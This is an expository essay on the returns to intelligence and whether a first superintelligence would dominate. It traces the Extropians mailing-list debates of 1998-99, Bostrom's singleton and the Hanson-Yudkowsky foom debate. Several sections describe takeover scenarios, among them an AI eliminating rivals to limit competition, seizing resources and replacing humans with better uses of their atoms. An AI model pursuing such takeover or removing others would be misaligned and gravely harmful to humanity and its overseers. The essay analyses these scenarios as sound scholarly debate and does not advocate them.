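# Returns to intelligence and whether one superintelligence would dominate

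## What the question asks

Forecasters of artificial intelligence disagree about whether the first system far more capable than any human would take control of the world or remain one power among several. The answer depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent achieves with each further gain in cognitive ability, and on whether an agent that could seize everything would gain more by trading.

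The argument took much of its present shape in 1998 and 1999 on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum about future technology. In *Re: IA vs. AI*, den Otter (1999) held that a sufficiently powerful machine would gain nothing from having equals. In *SI Comparative Advantage*, Anders Sandberg (1999) expected advancing machines to buy services from one another and from weaker parties. Both positions still have defenders. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts recent expert statements into three camps. The "dominance doctrine" holds that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. The "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will do much of the work people do now, without any one actor prevailing. The third camp agrees with the first about the technology's speed and power but expects humans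 to lose control of it and the machine itself to dominate.

### Three relations with one name

"Returns to intelligence" covers three relations: how computing power affects ability, how ability affects further gains in ability, and how ability affects wealth or power. These relations need not have the same shape.

Added computing power yields diminishing gains in ability on several tasks that researchers have measured. Thompson and colleagues found in 2022 that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*. The best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but nobody supposes that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. How discouraging these results are depends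 on the scale used to measure ability. In chess, every further 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in rating means exponential growth in those odds.

Ability may also lead to further ability, if a capable machine can design a better one. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and named it the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated the quantitative question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron released by splitting uranium atoms. With k below one, a reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

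For AI, the corresponding number is how much further improvement each improvement produces. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, whose "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. That could easily be false. If a system gains ability only as the logarithm of the work it puts in, a case Yudkowsky calls a "fizzle", then a million units of work yield about 14 units of improvement. A second round with 1,000,014 units yields almost exactly the same 14, so self-improvement stops mattering after one round. Yudkowsky thinks the evidence is against a fizzle. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the step before (a comparison Yudkowsky admits is badly oversimplified), and humans have never been able to use the gains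 from an invention to make their brains larger or faster, as a machine could. Economists have since modeled the question with growth equations, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that a great deal depends on how long each generation of machines takes to produce the next.

Intuitions differ most about the step from ability to wealth or power. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) credits humanity's dominance over other animals to its brains, which suggests that greater ability brings much more power. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, looks at individual people and finds almost no such relation. He notes that physicists do not run the world, and argues that power goes to those with the authority and trust to make many others cooperate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam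 engine, died in poverty, although Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. The two observations are compatible because ability seems to benefit a population far more than it benefits any one member. Which observation applies to AI then depends on whether an AI's copies would act as a population with a common purpose. One reader made a similar point in reply to Patel, imagining thousands of near-identical copies that combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill.

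Physical constraints also limit what added intelligence can achieve. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector and assume that each needs the other. Better teaching materials, for instance, help only as far as teachers and classrooms can deliver them. In their model, if the physical sector doesn't grow, each addition of intelligence is worth less than the last. They acknowledge that this result follows from the assumption. If intelligence can substitute for physical inputs, output in the same model keeps rising as AI accumulates.

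Evidence about one of these relations is therefore weak evidence about the others. For example, a system could improve its own software every week even if a new factory still took three years to build.

### One mind, one firm, one ruler

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. This definition doesn't specify what the system owns or controls.

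A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world if it tries. The term comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, Katja Grace (2014) points out that AI systems could together outproduce humanity without giving anyone such an advantage, because different parties might control different copies. Writers on national security now apply the idea to states, and some set a very high bar. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a military advantage as decisive only if a nuclear-armed rival can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

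Takeover means that one agent or group gains lasting control over everyone else's resources without their consent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the word more broadly, to include people handing decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster than they are. Humans could lose just as much control this way, without anyone having to win a fight.

Bostrom calls a world under one top authority a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it most fully, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. So would a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself, if it coordinated behaviour across the whole world. A singleton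 could therefore form without a takeover, for example if people voted for one.

In a November mailing list post, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) explained that a singleton "does not imply a unity of mind" and could contain many independent minds, including human ones. He was correcting the list's readers, who tended to picture one enormous mind. The concept had more to do with global efficiency, meaning a world that does not waste its resources on races between rivals.

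The correction matters because one mind, one firm and one ruler are different outcomes, and each can occur without the others. If a single AI model ran everywhere but its copies worked for competing owners with opposed aims, there would be one mind, in a sense, but no ruler. Or one company might supply all the world's AI and sell it to thousands of organisations, adjusted to each customer's goals. Grace describes a case like this, in which the company's AI has in some sense taken over the world while the agents that act serve much of society. There could also be one ruler without one mind or one firm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, warns of a "strategic monopoly", in which one state uses AI to put its rivals at its mercy. Such a state would still have ministries, contractors and any number of separate AI systems.

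An argument against one of these outcomes may not rule out another. Patel doubts that a single AI will outthink the world, but expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means. This is an argument against rule by one mind, but it still allows for rule by one very successful firm.

The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest. Bostrom's 2009 essay contrasts a transition that is "abrupt and singular" with one that is "gradual and multi-polar", but the speed of the transition and the number of powers that survive it are separate matters. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a world that begins with several advanced AIs and ends with one, because small differences between them compound as each adds computing power and improves itself.

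### The costs of size

Whoever rules or outcompetes the world has to run something very large, and size has drawbacks as well as benefits. One benefit is a lower cost per unit, which economists call an economy of scale. Suppose a bakery spends $200 a day on its shop and oven, plus $1 a loaf on flour and labour. Each loaf costs $3 if the bakery makes 100 a day, but only $1.50 if it makes 400, because the $200 is spread over four times as many loaves.

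Now the owner opens forty shops. Buying flour by the truckload saves 10 cents a loaf, but the chain needs area managers, accountants and a delivery schedule. Head office hears about a broken oven two days late, and bakers wait for permission to change a recipe that customers dislike. If all this adds 40 cents a loaf, each loaf costs the chain $1.80, and an independent baker down the road can undersell it. These are diseconomies of scale, costs that make each unit more expensive as an organisation grows. The chain can survive them, but it stops growing well before it has bought every bakery in the country.

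Bostrom conceded in the 2005 paper that extra layers of bureaucracy would greatly burden some singletons. Whether this burden outweighed the gains from coordination, such as an end to arms races, would depend on the singleton's structure and technology and on how bad the coordination problems were. Bostrom also thought it was wrong to assume that every singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large human bureaucracy. According to the economic theory of the firm, much of the inefficiency of large organizations comes from people knowing and wanting different things. Copies of one program might avoid some of this inefficiency, though copies working on different tasks would soon know different things too.

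### Diminishing returns and a prize for the best

Diminishing returns to intelligence do not mathematically rule out one superintelligence dominating the world, even if each further gain takes more resources than the last.

If a firm doubles its output whenever its computing power grows tenfold, its output is proportional to computing power raised to the exponent 0.3, since 10^0.3 is about 2. The figures below start from one unit of computing power and one unit of output.

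| Computing power | Output | Extra output per extra unit of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 10 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.0044 |

Each stage yields a fifth as much per unit as the stage before, so returns diminish steeply. A firm that sold its output by the kilogram would soon stop buying computers.

If one of two such firms has 20 per cent more computing power than the other, its output is 5.6 per cent higher. In a market that pays each firm in proportion to its output, the leader takes a little over 51 per cent of the revenue. If the two are instead racing for a patent or the only contract on offer, and the better entry takes the whole prize, the leader gets everything, with the same production curve and the same 5.6 per cent lead.

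So diminishing returns alone do not rule out dominance. Steep returns do not guarantee it either, because two equal firms with steep returns stay equal. How far the winner-take-all result applies also depends on luck and on what happens after the first contest. A small edge wins reliably only where it matters more than chance. After a win, that edge grows if the winner can spend the prize on more computers, but disappears if everyone can copy the winning entry.

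### What dominance needs

For a modest lead to become lasting control of the world, four conditions have to hold.

For one superintelligence to dominate, its lead has to grow. A six-month head start is worth about 3.5 per cent in a field that doubles its performance every ten years, and a factor of 64 in a field that doubles every month. But that factor stays at 64 while both sides double at the same pace, and widens only if progress accelerates or the follower falls further behind in time. This is why adherents of the dominance doctrine emphasize AI that does AI research. Amadori and colleagues report their view that once such AI exists, any gap could only increase. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a dissenting note to Grace's guide that a small group normally does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need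 something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. A reader objected that a project need not outweigh the whole economy if it can overpower the right part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

To dominate, a leader must keep most of what it learns from reaching its rivals. This spillover narrows the lead, so the outcome depends on whether the leader pulls ahead faster than its knowledge spreads. *The Manhattan Trap* makes this point about states, arguing that advantage is always relative. If advanced AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the country that developed it first would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

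The organisation has to stay efficient when it is large. A leader that grows from one data centre to a planet faces the bakery chain's problems at a scale no firm or empire has managed, while its smaller rivals do not.

Finally, an agent has to gain more from takeover than from trade. Christiano observed that small groups with a new technology usually sell or lease it, because it is more useful when used at a larger scale. Grace gives the example of writing. Someone who invented it alone should probably not have hoarded it to try to seize power, however promising the plan looked. An agent choosing between takeover and trade would have to weigh the likely losses from a failed takeover against the risk that its trading partners grow strong enough to attempt one themselves.

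## What was argued in 1999, and on what evidence

Members of the Extropians mailing list raised all the conditions for dominance within about a year, mostly in short posts and often replying to one another the same day. Hardly anyone doubted that machines would one day far exceed humans. Members disagreed about how fast that would happen and whether such a machine would need anyone else.

### The 1998 discussion of Vinge's singularity

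In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this change the singularity. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, which gathered written comments and then moved to the Extropians mailing list for open debate from 6 to 20 September.

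Max More, a philosopher and one of the list's best-known members, expected a "surge" instead. He accepted that machines would reach human ability but saw no reason for a sudden jump beyond it. He argued that the world already had many human-level minds, and that its cognitive scientists had not yet built anything smarter than themselves. He also argued that a superintelligence would need money and people's cooperation before it could change much, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it.

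In his comment, Sandberg argued that advanced projects need specialists in many fields, so a small group would struggle to get far ahead of everyone else in all of them, and if it hired the specialists it would no longer be small. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely lay somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. That range allows for either a takeover by one country or no takeover at all.

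Yudkowsky gave the most explicit calculation. Computer speeds had been doubling about every two years, with humans doing the research. If computers as capable as those humans took over the work, they would need two years for the next doubling. They would then run twice as fast, so the doubling after that would take one year, and the next six months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, at which point the model gives infinite speed.

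Hanson replied that more thinking had not sped up hardware progress in the past. The world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in hardware's doubling time, and he argued that nobody would expect twice as many hardware researchers to halve it. The comparison is imperfect, because extra researchers often duplicate one another's work, while one researcher who thinks twice as fast does not. Hanson allowed that if total computing power was what mattered, the economy might eventually double every two years or so, but he was unsure whether that would be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

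Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to illustrate positive feedback. His actual forecast rested on his own judgement, which nobody else could test. He thought he could produce a machine of transhuman technical ability within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### January 1999: hardware, skill and the first crystal

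The argument resumed over a scenario from another member, Billy Brown, in which a machine of roughly human ability improves itself into a superintelligence within days. Sandberg went through Yudkowsky's defence of the scenario line by line in *Re: Paths to Uploading*, a post of 7 January.

Yudkowsky argued that people would get smarter if someone could add neurons to the human brain and integrate them. Sandberg, writing as a neuroscientist, replied that the number of neurons only limits how much information a brain can hold, and that the pattern of connections makes it smart. He said that adding neurons at random would be easy, citing a gene that causes enormous brain growth in mice, but that integrating them would be difficult.

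Yudkowsky also expected the machine to do much of its thinking by searching through possibilities, with good guidance about where to look, so that extra processors would give much better results without an exponential increase in power. Sandberg asked about combinatorial explosions. If every step of a plan offers ten options, a six-step plan has a million versions and a seven-step plan has ten million, so ten times the hardware adds only one step. If guidance cuts the ten options to two, the same tenfold increase adds more than three. How much extra hardware helps depends on how good the guidance is, and neither of them had a figure for that.

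Yudkowsky and Sandberg agreed that software might be harder than hardware but drew opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky thought that by the time anyone had written a working self-improving program, the available computers would far exceed the human brain. Sandberg pointed out that the program would then face the same hard problem, which had taken many person-years and people with diverse skills and outlooks. Both inferences are sound, because spare hardware would give the program one large jump at the start, and the difficulty of writing software would slow every later improvement.

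Yudkowsky called skill "a poor substitute for smartness" and asked how long a modern person, sent back a hundred thousand years, would need to out-invent hunters who had used spears all their lives. Sandberg wondered how well he could build waterwheels, melt metal or make a steam engine, and noticed that any success would come from what he already knew. He then asked whether Yudkowsky, with his intellect, would find more food on an island than a stupid survivalist.

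Sandberg has the stronger argument about a person, since nearly everything the time traveller knows came from other people. It is less clear who is right about a machine. Yudkowsky said a machine could look up answers on the Internet, and Sandberg asked how a program with common sense but no scientific education would design a good robot body. Today's language models learn from a large part of the written record before anyone uses them, so they start out knowing more than the program in Sandberg's question. They may still lack the practical skill that people never write down.

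Sandberg asked why anyone assumed that the new machine could break into any system, especially with other AIs around. Yudkowsky replied, "In a supersaturated solution, the first crystal wins." Sandberg answered, "But in a solution filled with small crystals, none can grow."

A supersaturated solution contains more dissolved material than it can stably hold, so a single seed crystal can draw out the excess. If there are many seeds, they share the excess and each stays small. The disagreement about AI is mainly over how many comparable systems exist when fast growth begins.

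Sandberg thought some of those systems could act as guards. Yudkowsky objected that a guard would have to be smarter than whatever it was guarding against. Sandberg disagreed, because defenders know their own system, an intruder does not, and the defenders can cut the network connection if things go badly.

Yudkowsky also expected so much positive feedback that neither human actions nor starting conditions would affect the result much. Sandberg pointed out that positive feedback amplifies small differences, which makes starting conditions matter more. But this also counts against his own side, since positive feedback would amplify a small lead too.

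### August 1999: what a superintelligence would want from others

The debate that summer was about motives. More had suggested that additional minds would simply mean more partners for productive exchange. On 1 August, den Otter replied with a two-step argument.

Den Otter first argued that a superintelligence would gain nothing from having peers. If it ran into an obstacle, it could manufacture more computing modules or try new ways of thinking, and it would have billions of years to find a solution. If it wanted company, it could create another mind, though den Otter expected it to drop the wish for company altogether. Den Otter then argued that having peers would be worse than having none, because they might want to harm the first superintelligence and would leave fewer resources for it. A rational entity would therefore try to limit the number of its competitors.

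The first step works only if the machine loses little by waiting. Yudkowsky replied within four hours, agreeing with nearly all of den Otter's case but questioning this assumption. He had once worked with a scenario in which each lost second reduced the final good by a factor of 10^60, and he now gave even odds that such beings would feel any urgency. If delay does serious harm, buying a finished design from someone else may be better than waiting for one's own. The second step explains why a superintelligence might want its rivals gone, but doesn't account for the downsides of removing them.

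More responded to the idea of total control by saying that omnipotence belonged in religion, and that even "superpowerful and ultraintelligent beings" should benefit from cooperation. He did not say what they would buy from each other. Sandberg tried to explain this on 17 August, in a thread that Julian Assange, later the founder of WikiLeaks, had helped to start. Assange argued that selection would favour superintelligences motivated to control the material that minds run on. These would proliferate, and "others will become food". His argument does not require any machine to reason its way to hostility.

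Sandberg imagined a machine too busy designing its new cognitive core to write its own user interface. It would hire another machine to do the job and might give that machine its old core in return. Repeated many times, such deals would favour specialists over machines that did everything themselves. The result would be a long chain of economic entities, and the most advanced would always have competitors of nearly the same power.

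In this scenario, a leader that gives suppliers its old core in exchange for their work also gives them most of the ability it recently had, so the gap between them stays small. A machine that wanted to dominate would have good reason to refuse such deals and do the work itself, even if that took more resources.

Robert Bradbury, another member, listed ways in which superintelligences around different stars might differ, including the star's energy, the metals available, the level of radiation and the machine's position in a galactic communications network. Sandberg added differences of mind and culture. He suggested that superintelligences might trade heuristics, or rules of thumb for hard problems, and cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's example of coordinating a robot's hands.

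Chris Hibbert made the best-known economic argument on 25 August, when he explained comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both parties even when one is better at everything. He wrote that everyone gains if the weaker producers work where their disadvantage is smallest, and that all traders lose if the worst producers stop. He then doubted his conclusion because it might be "old-fashioned static economics", which takes the set of producers as fixed, whereas the worst producers might disappear from the population over the long term. He suggested that being biological might be the kind of inherited trait that would cause this.

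Yudkowsky raised two objections within the hour. The first was that chimpanzees "are not famous for migrating to janitorial jobs". Bradbury replied that comparative advantage requires both parties to be able to do the job, so the example shows only that some creatures have nothing to sell. Humans can do far more than chimpanzees, but nobody on the list could say whether a superintelligence would have any use for human work.

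Yudkowsky's second objection, which is more serious, was that comparative advantage fails if the worst producers are using resources that the best producers could put to better use. The principle compares trade with isolation and assumes that each side keeps its own land and materials, so it does not show that trade is better for the best producers than seizing those resources.

Lee Daniel Crocker tried to answer this objection by arguing that, to survive, humans would only have to produce something the superintelligence valued slightly more than their atoms and the energy that kept them alive. Art or amusing behaviour might be enough. Yudkowsky replied that the same atoms could run far more entertaining creatures, so a machine that was really optimising would replace humans with those. Humans must therefore be worth more to the machine than the best alternative use of their atoms, and this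 threshold rises as the machine finds better uses.

Bradbury noticed that distance could protect the weak. If taking over a remote producer used a hundred years of a star's output and returned a tenth of its raw materials over a thousand years, a superintelligence would leave even a terrible producer alone. But distance would also reduce trade. In a second post, Bradbury equated the wait for a delivery with several years of computing at 10^42 instructions per second, so only extremely rare information would be worth ordering. He added that someone on Earth surely has a large comparative advantage in making flint spearheads, but nobody has seen that person list a company on the stock market. Humans would share a planet with the first superintelligence, so distance would not protect them.

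### September 1999: a worldwide division of labour

On 9 September, Hanson (1999) moved the argument from motives back to economics in *Dreams of Autarky*. Autarky means self-sufficiency, and Hanson thought futurists expected far too much of it. His examples included space colonies and small factories that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves. Another was the "local singularity", in which a small group suddenly grows powerful enough to take over everything.

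The essay that most readers now find on the web is a revision from September 2001, by which time Hanson had added figures and stated the argument more fully. The essay's first premise is that modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour. Goods travel far to their buyers and contain parts from other distant places, and the gains from regional specialisation greatly exceed the cost of transport. Innovation also benefits from a larger economy. Smaller chips keep getting harder to design, for instance, but a richer world can spend more on designing them. When regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

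Hanson thought growth could speed up again, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together. He estimated that the world economy had doubled about every two hundred thousand years before farming, about every thousand years between farming and industry, and about every fifteen years over the previous century.

Hanson's second premise was that a local takeover would require a technology in which progress depends only on earlier progress in that same technology. The group would need to be able to keep making that progress at will, and the progress would have to be enough for the group to overpower the world. He used nanotechnology, meaning manufacture with atomic precision, to show how demanding these conditions are. Manufacturing made up about 15 per cent of economic output, but its physical equipment made up only about 5 per cent, and nanotechnology could directly make only the equipment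 cheap. Making the rest cheap would require automating quality control, waste management and recovery from errors, which required AI far beyond anything in existence.

The third premise is that the world "has not yet seen a technology fitting this description". This sentence appears only in the 2001 text. The premise is weaker than the other two, because the absence of such a technology up to 2001 is weak evidence about a machine that can do research. Hanson conceded that autarky was physically possible, and asked whether its benefits would exceed its costs.

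Hanson's argument also doesn't account for copying. In his argument, gains come from specialists who work near one another and improve their own trade. A group with a million copies of a capable program might train them for different jobs and create its own division of labour, though it would still need materials and machines from outside. Hanson also predicted that software would become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone built a single module that could pass for human in conversation. Large language models don't fit this prediction, since one model can now both hold a broad conversation and write software. But the companies that train them buy chips and electricity from a long chain of suppliers, much as one would expect from his first premise.

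Hanson also offered a psychological explanation, that people picture the future in terms of small, largely self-sufficient tribes because human minds evolved in them. This might explain why someone would believe in a local takeover, but it does not show that the belief is false.

The discussion that followed narrowed the disagreement. Hanson had written that people usually feared a takeover by a small lab or something similar. Yudkowsky replied on 17 September that he expected a takeover to require at least a small country or a major corporation, and more likely a large country. He thought a small lab could manage it only if AI had already partly automated design work when someone invented the "assembler", a machine that builds things molecule by molecule. If a small lab invented the assembler without such AI, several large powers might get hold of it, which he considered worse.

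Hanson accepted the point about size the same day and said he had incorporated it. The 2001 text describes the group as a small country or large corporation. The change made the economics of organisations more relevant, since a group of that size already has departments, managers and suppliers.

Yudkowsky and Hanson still disagreed widely about how hard conquest would be. Yudkowsky thought intuitions differed because people pictured the technology differently. He argued that even crude nanotechnology could conquer most countries if it could slip past security and set off small explosions in exact locations. Hanson thought this vastly underestimated the difficulty of taking over the world, which the cartoon mice Pinky and the Brain fail to do in every episode. Neither gave an example of a country that had fallen in this way, or worked through what the attacker would have to do after the initial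 attack. They resumed the dispute at much greater length in 2008.

### December 1999: the physics of a very large mind

If one mind did take over everything, it might then build itself a computer on the scale of a planet, which enthusiasts called a "Jupiter brain". Sandberg (1999) worked out the limits physics would place on such an object in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. Hanson announced the paper to the list on 28 December.

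The main constraint for this question is the speed of light. Jupiter is about 140,000 kilometres across, and light travels 300,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes 0.47 seconds to cross it. In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg also gives the average delay between two random points in a sphere, which is slightly more than the time light takes to travel one radius. For Jupiter, that is about a quarter of a second.

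A human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of a few hundred milliseconds. Sandberg concluded that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend over 30,000 kilometres, the distance light covers in a tenth of a second, before delays began to slow it down. Jupiter is nearly five times as wide, so a single human-like mind that filled it would have to think at about a fifth of normal speed. By the same arithmetic, a mind a thousand times faster than a human's could be at most 30 kilometres across, and one a million times faster only 30 metres.

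Sandberg compared systems by dividing the time a signal takes to cross each one by the time a processing step takes. In a human brain, signals travel about 0.1 metres at around 100 metres a second, which takes a thousandth of a second. A neuron's basic cycle takes about as long, so the ratio is about one. The last two rows below are Sandberg's own designs, and both assume that a processing step takes a trillionth of a second.

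| System | Signal delay, in processing steps |
|---|---|
| Microprocessor in 1999 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Human brain | about 1 |
| "Zeus", a solid sphere 18,000 km across | about 40 billion |
| "Uranos", a swarm of computers around a star | about 670 trillion |

Zeus is much smaller than Jupiter because a solid ball of diamond collapses under its own weight at a radius of roughly 9,800 kilometres. Sandberg put Zeus's processors in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface and filled the interior with the links between them, which take up about 2,200 times as much space. Because the links get longer as the sphere grows, doubling the radius at the same processor density would give eight times as many processors but would need sixteen times the volume of long-distance links. This diseconomy of scale comes from geometry, so better management would not remove it.

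A mind of this kind would have to think in semi-independent parts. Sandberg saw a precedent in the human brain, where fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement and slower, higher-level ones step in to regulate them, yet people still experience themselves as one mind. He conjectured that a much larger mind could add more levels and remain unified at the top, with the highest levels running very slowly.

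Physics therefore counts against a planet-sized mind that thinks one thought at a time, but it does not show that the parts would pursue different goals. The constraint is also mild on Earth. A signal moving along the surface at the speed of light could reach the far side in about 0.07 seconds, within Sandberg's limit for a mind at human speed. Only a much faster mind, or one spread well beyond Earth, would have to let its parts act alone for what felt to them like a long time. Sandberg left software out of his calculations, but suspected that the difficulty of writing reliable programs might make some of these objects uneconomical even where physics allowed them.

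### What evidence each side had

In January Sandberg had asked Yudkowsky what "evidence or arguments" he had for assuming that a superintelligence would outwit any human in all respects. The same question applied to the claims of almost everyone else on the list.

Hanson had the most data. Economists had studied the gains from specialisation for two centuries, and his growth estimates covered a much longer period. But every producer in the data was a person or a group of people, and human specialists take decades to train and cannot be copied. The data therefore cannot show how much an agent that could copy its best specialist overnight would gain from trade.

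Den Otter and Yudkowsky relied on imagined machines and comparisons with other animals. In the chimpanzee example, humans do dominate a less intelligent relative and buy nothing from it. But this is only one case, and Hanson could have used it too, since humans reached that position while trading among themselves.

No general-purpose AI program existed in 1999, so nobody could measure how such a program's ability rose with its computing power, or test whether a group of capable AI agents would trade or fight. The available evidence also could not rule out either very fast or very slow self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected the decisive phase to take milliseconds, but in the same post he called centuries "equally plausible" if the process hit a bottleneck.

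### The same people in 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the futurist Natasha Vita-More held an unmoderated online discussion called *The Conversation*. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) likened it to a revival, with the same people discussing the same issues as in the late 1990s.

Yudkowsky's hopes have changed more than his forecast. In August 1999 he was trying to bring superintelligence about sooner and was content to let it decide humanity's fate. He now holds that if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods, everyone will die. He expected that it would have no need of others both when he welcomed the prospect and later when he feared it, so that belief cannot have come from fear.

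According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the recording, More asked why many AIs with different starting points, training and pressures would all converge on the same behaviour against humans. He expected trade-offs, and he expected some machines to settle for enough. Yudkowsky argued that something with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, will look to you just like something with one. He said that Bill Gates wants many different things but is not going to give you a billion dollars. This is a good reply to the idea that complex goals make a machine kind, but it does not settle whether several unfriendly machines would restrain one another.

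Sandberg, who in 1999 had imagined loyal guard programs, still favoured defences. He now argued for many imperfect layers of protection, though he conceded that they would eventually fail. In his view, some threats, such as nuclear weapons, need control from the top, while others, such as computer viruses, can be left to antivirus companies and friendly hackers. He placed AI somewhere between the two. Vita-More argued for giving machines' preferences some weight, because people stop trading with anyone who keeps all the gains.

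Yudkowsky thought the four of them wanted much the same things. "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences," he said.

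## Historical cases of sudden dominance

In 2008, nine years after their exchange about small laboratories, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the question again on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. This time they disagreed mainly about which past events advanced AI would resemble. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts with guest contributions, a transcript of a 2011 in-person debate and some later restatements. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

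Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-written program would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

### Growth eras and Engelbart's team

Hanson started from growth rates. Earlier in 2008, he had revised his 1999 estimates in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article that divides human history into three eras.

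| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |

The first row rests on population, which rose from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million people over some two million years. Hanson assumed that it grew steadily in between, and he warned that the older figures were more speculative. A third jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months, if one divides 15 years by 250 and by 60. (Hanson's article gives a week to a month, which is somewhat faster than his own ratios imply.)

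Another reason he gave for expecting the whole economy to speed up together was that a large gain in one part of a big system usually adds little to the total. For example, the computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every couple of years, but people typing documents had hardly noticed.

Hanson also saw a trend for the gains from major transitions to spread more widely over time. The first living things left no trace of any rival form of life, and humans left other primates far behind, but the gains from farming and then industry were more widely shared. He attributed this to innovations leaking, since farmers could copy other farmers but chimpanzees could not copy a human brain. The trend is real but easy to overstate, because farmers still displaced most hunters and industrial states conquered much of the rest of the world.

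To test the idea of a local takeover, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It improves the tools it uses to make tools, keeps the improvements secret, and emerges when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, and so at improving computers. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

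Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not improve the most important part of the work. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain is then 2 per cent, because writers still have to think of the sentences. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it produces only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 per cent.

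Yudkowsky suggested that computers had made office workers 10 per cent more productive. Hanson found it hard to believe that the gain was so small. Yudkowsky answered that only the part of the gain that helps to build the next tool counts towards an intelligence explosion.

Both theories predict that Engelbart would fail, so his failure does little to decide between them. But it is evidence against the simpler belief that any team with self-improving tools will pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

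### Human brains and chimpanzee brains

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees split only a few million years ago, share about 95 per cent of their DNA and have brains with a similar general layout, yet humans now decide what happens to chimpanzees. He guessed that one change in the human line had made the next one easier: modelling other minds led to better models of one's own, which made language possible, and language then made cleverness more useful. He did not think that natural selection had been any stronger on the human line. On this view, steady effort can produce very uneven results. An AI that could redesign itself would add a feedback loop that human brains lack.

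Hanson replied that useful genes can't cross from one species to another, so the human innovation could spread only as humans spread. But people copy each other's ideas, and he asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the others. Yudkowsky thought that AIs with different designs would have little to exchange, which looks much weaker now that the leading language models share much the same basic design. Yudkowsky also said that humans could not install an improved piece of machine cognition in their own heads, even if AIs exchanged such improvements freely, and this is still true.

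In a restatement after the 2011 debate, Hanson added that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately increase their population. It only sped up population growth, and by his estimates the population still took a quarter of a million years to double. He inferred that the new brains helped mainly by spreading innovations.

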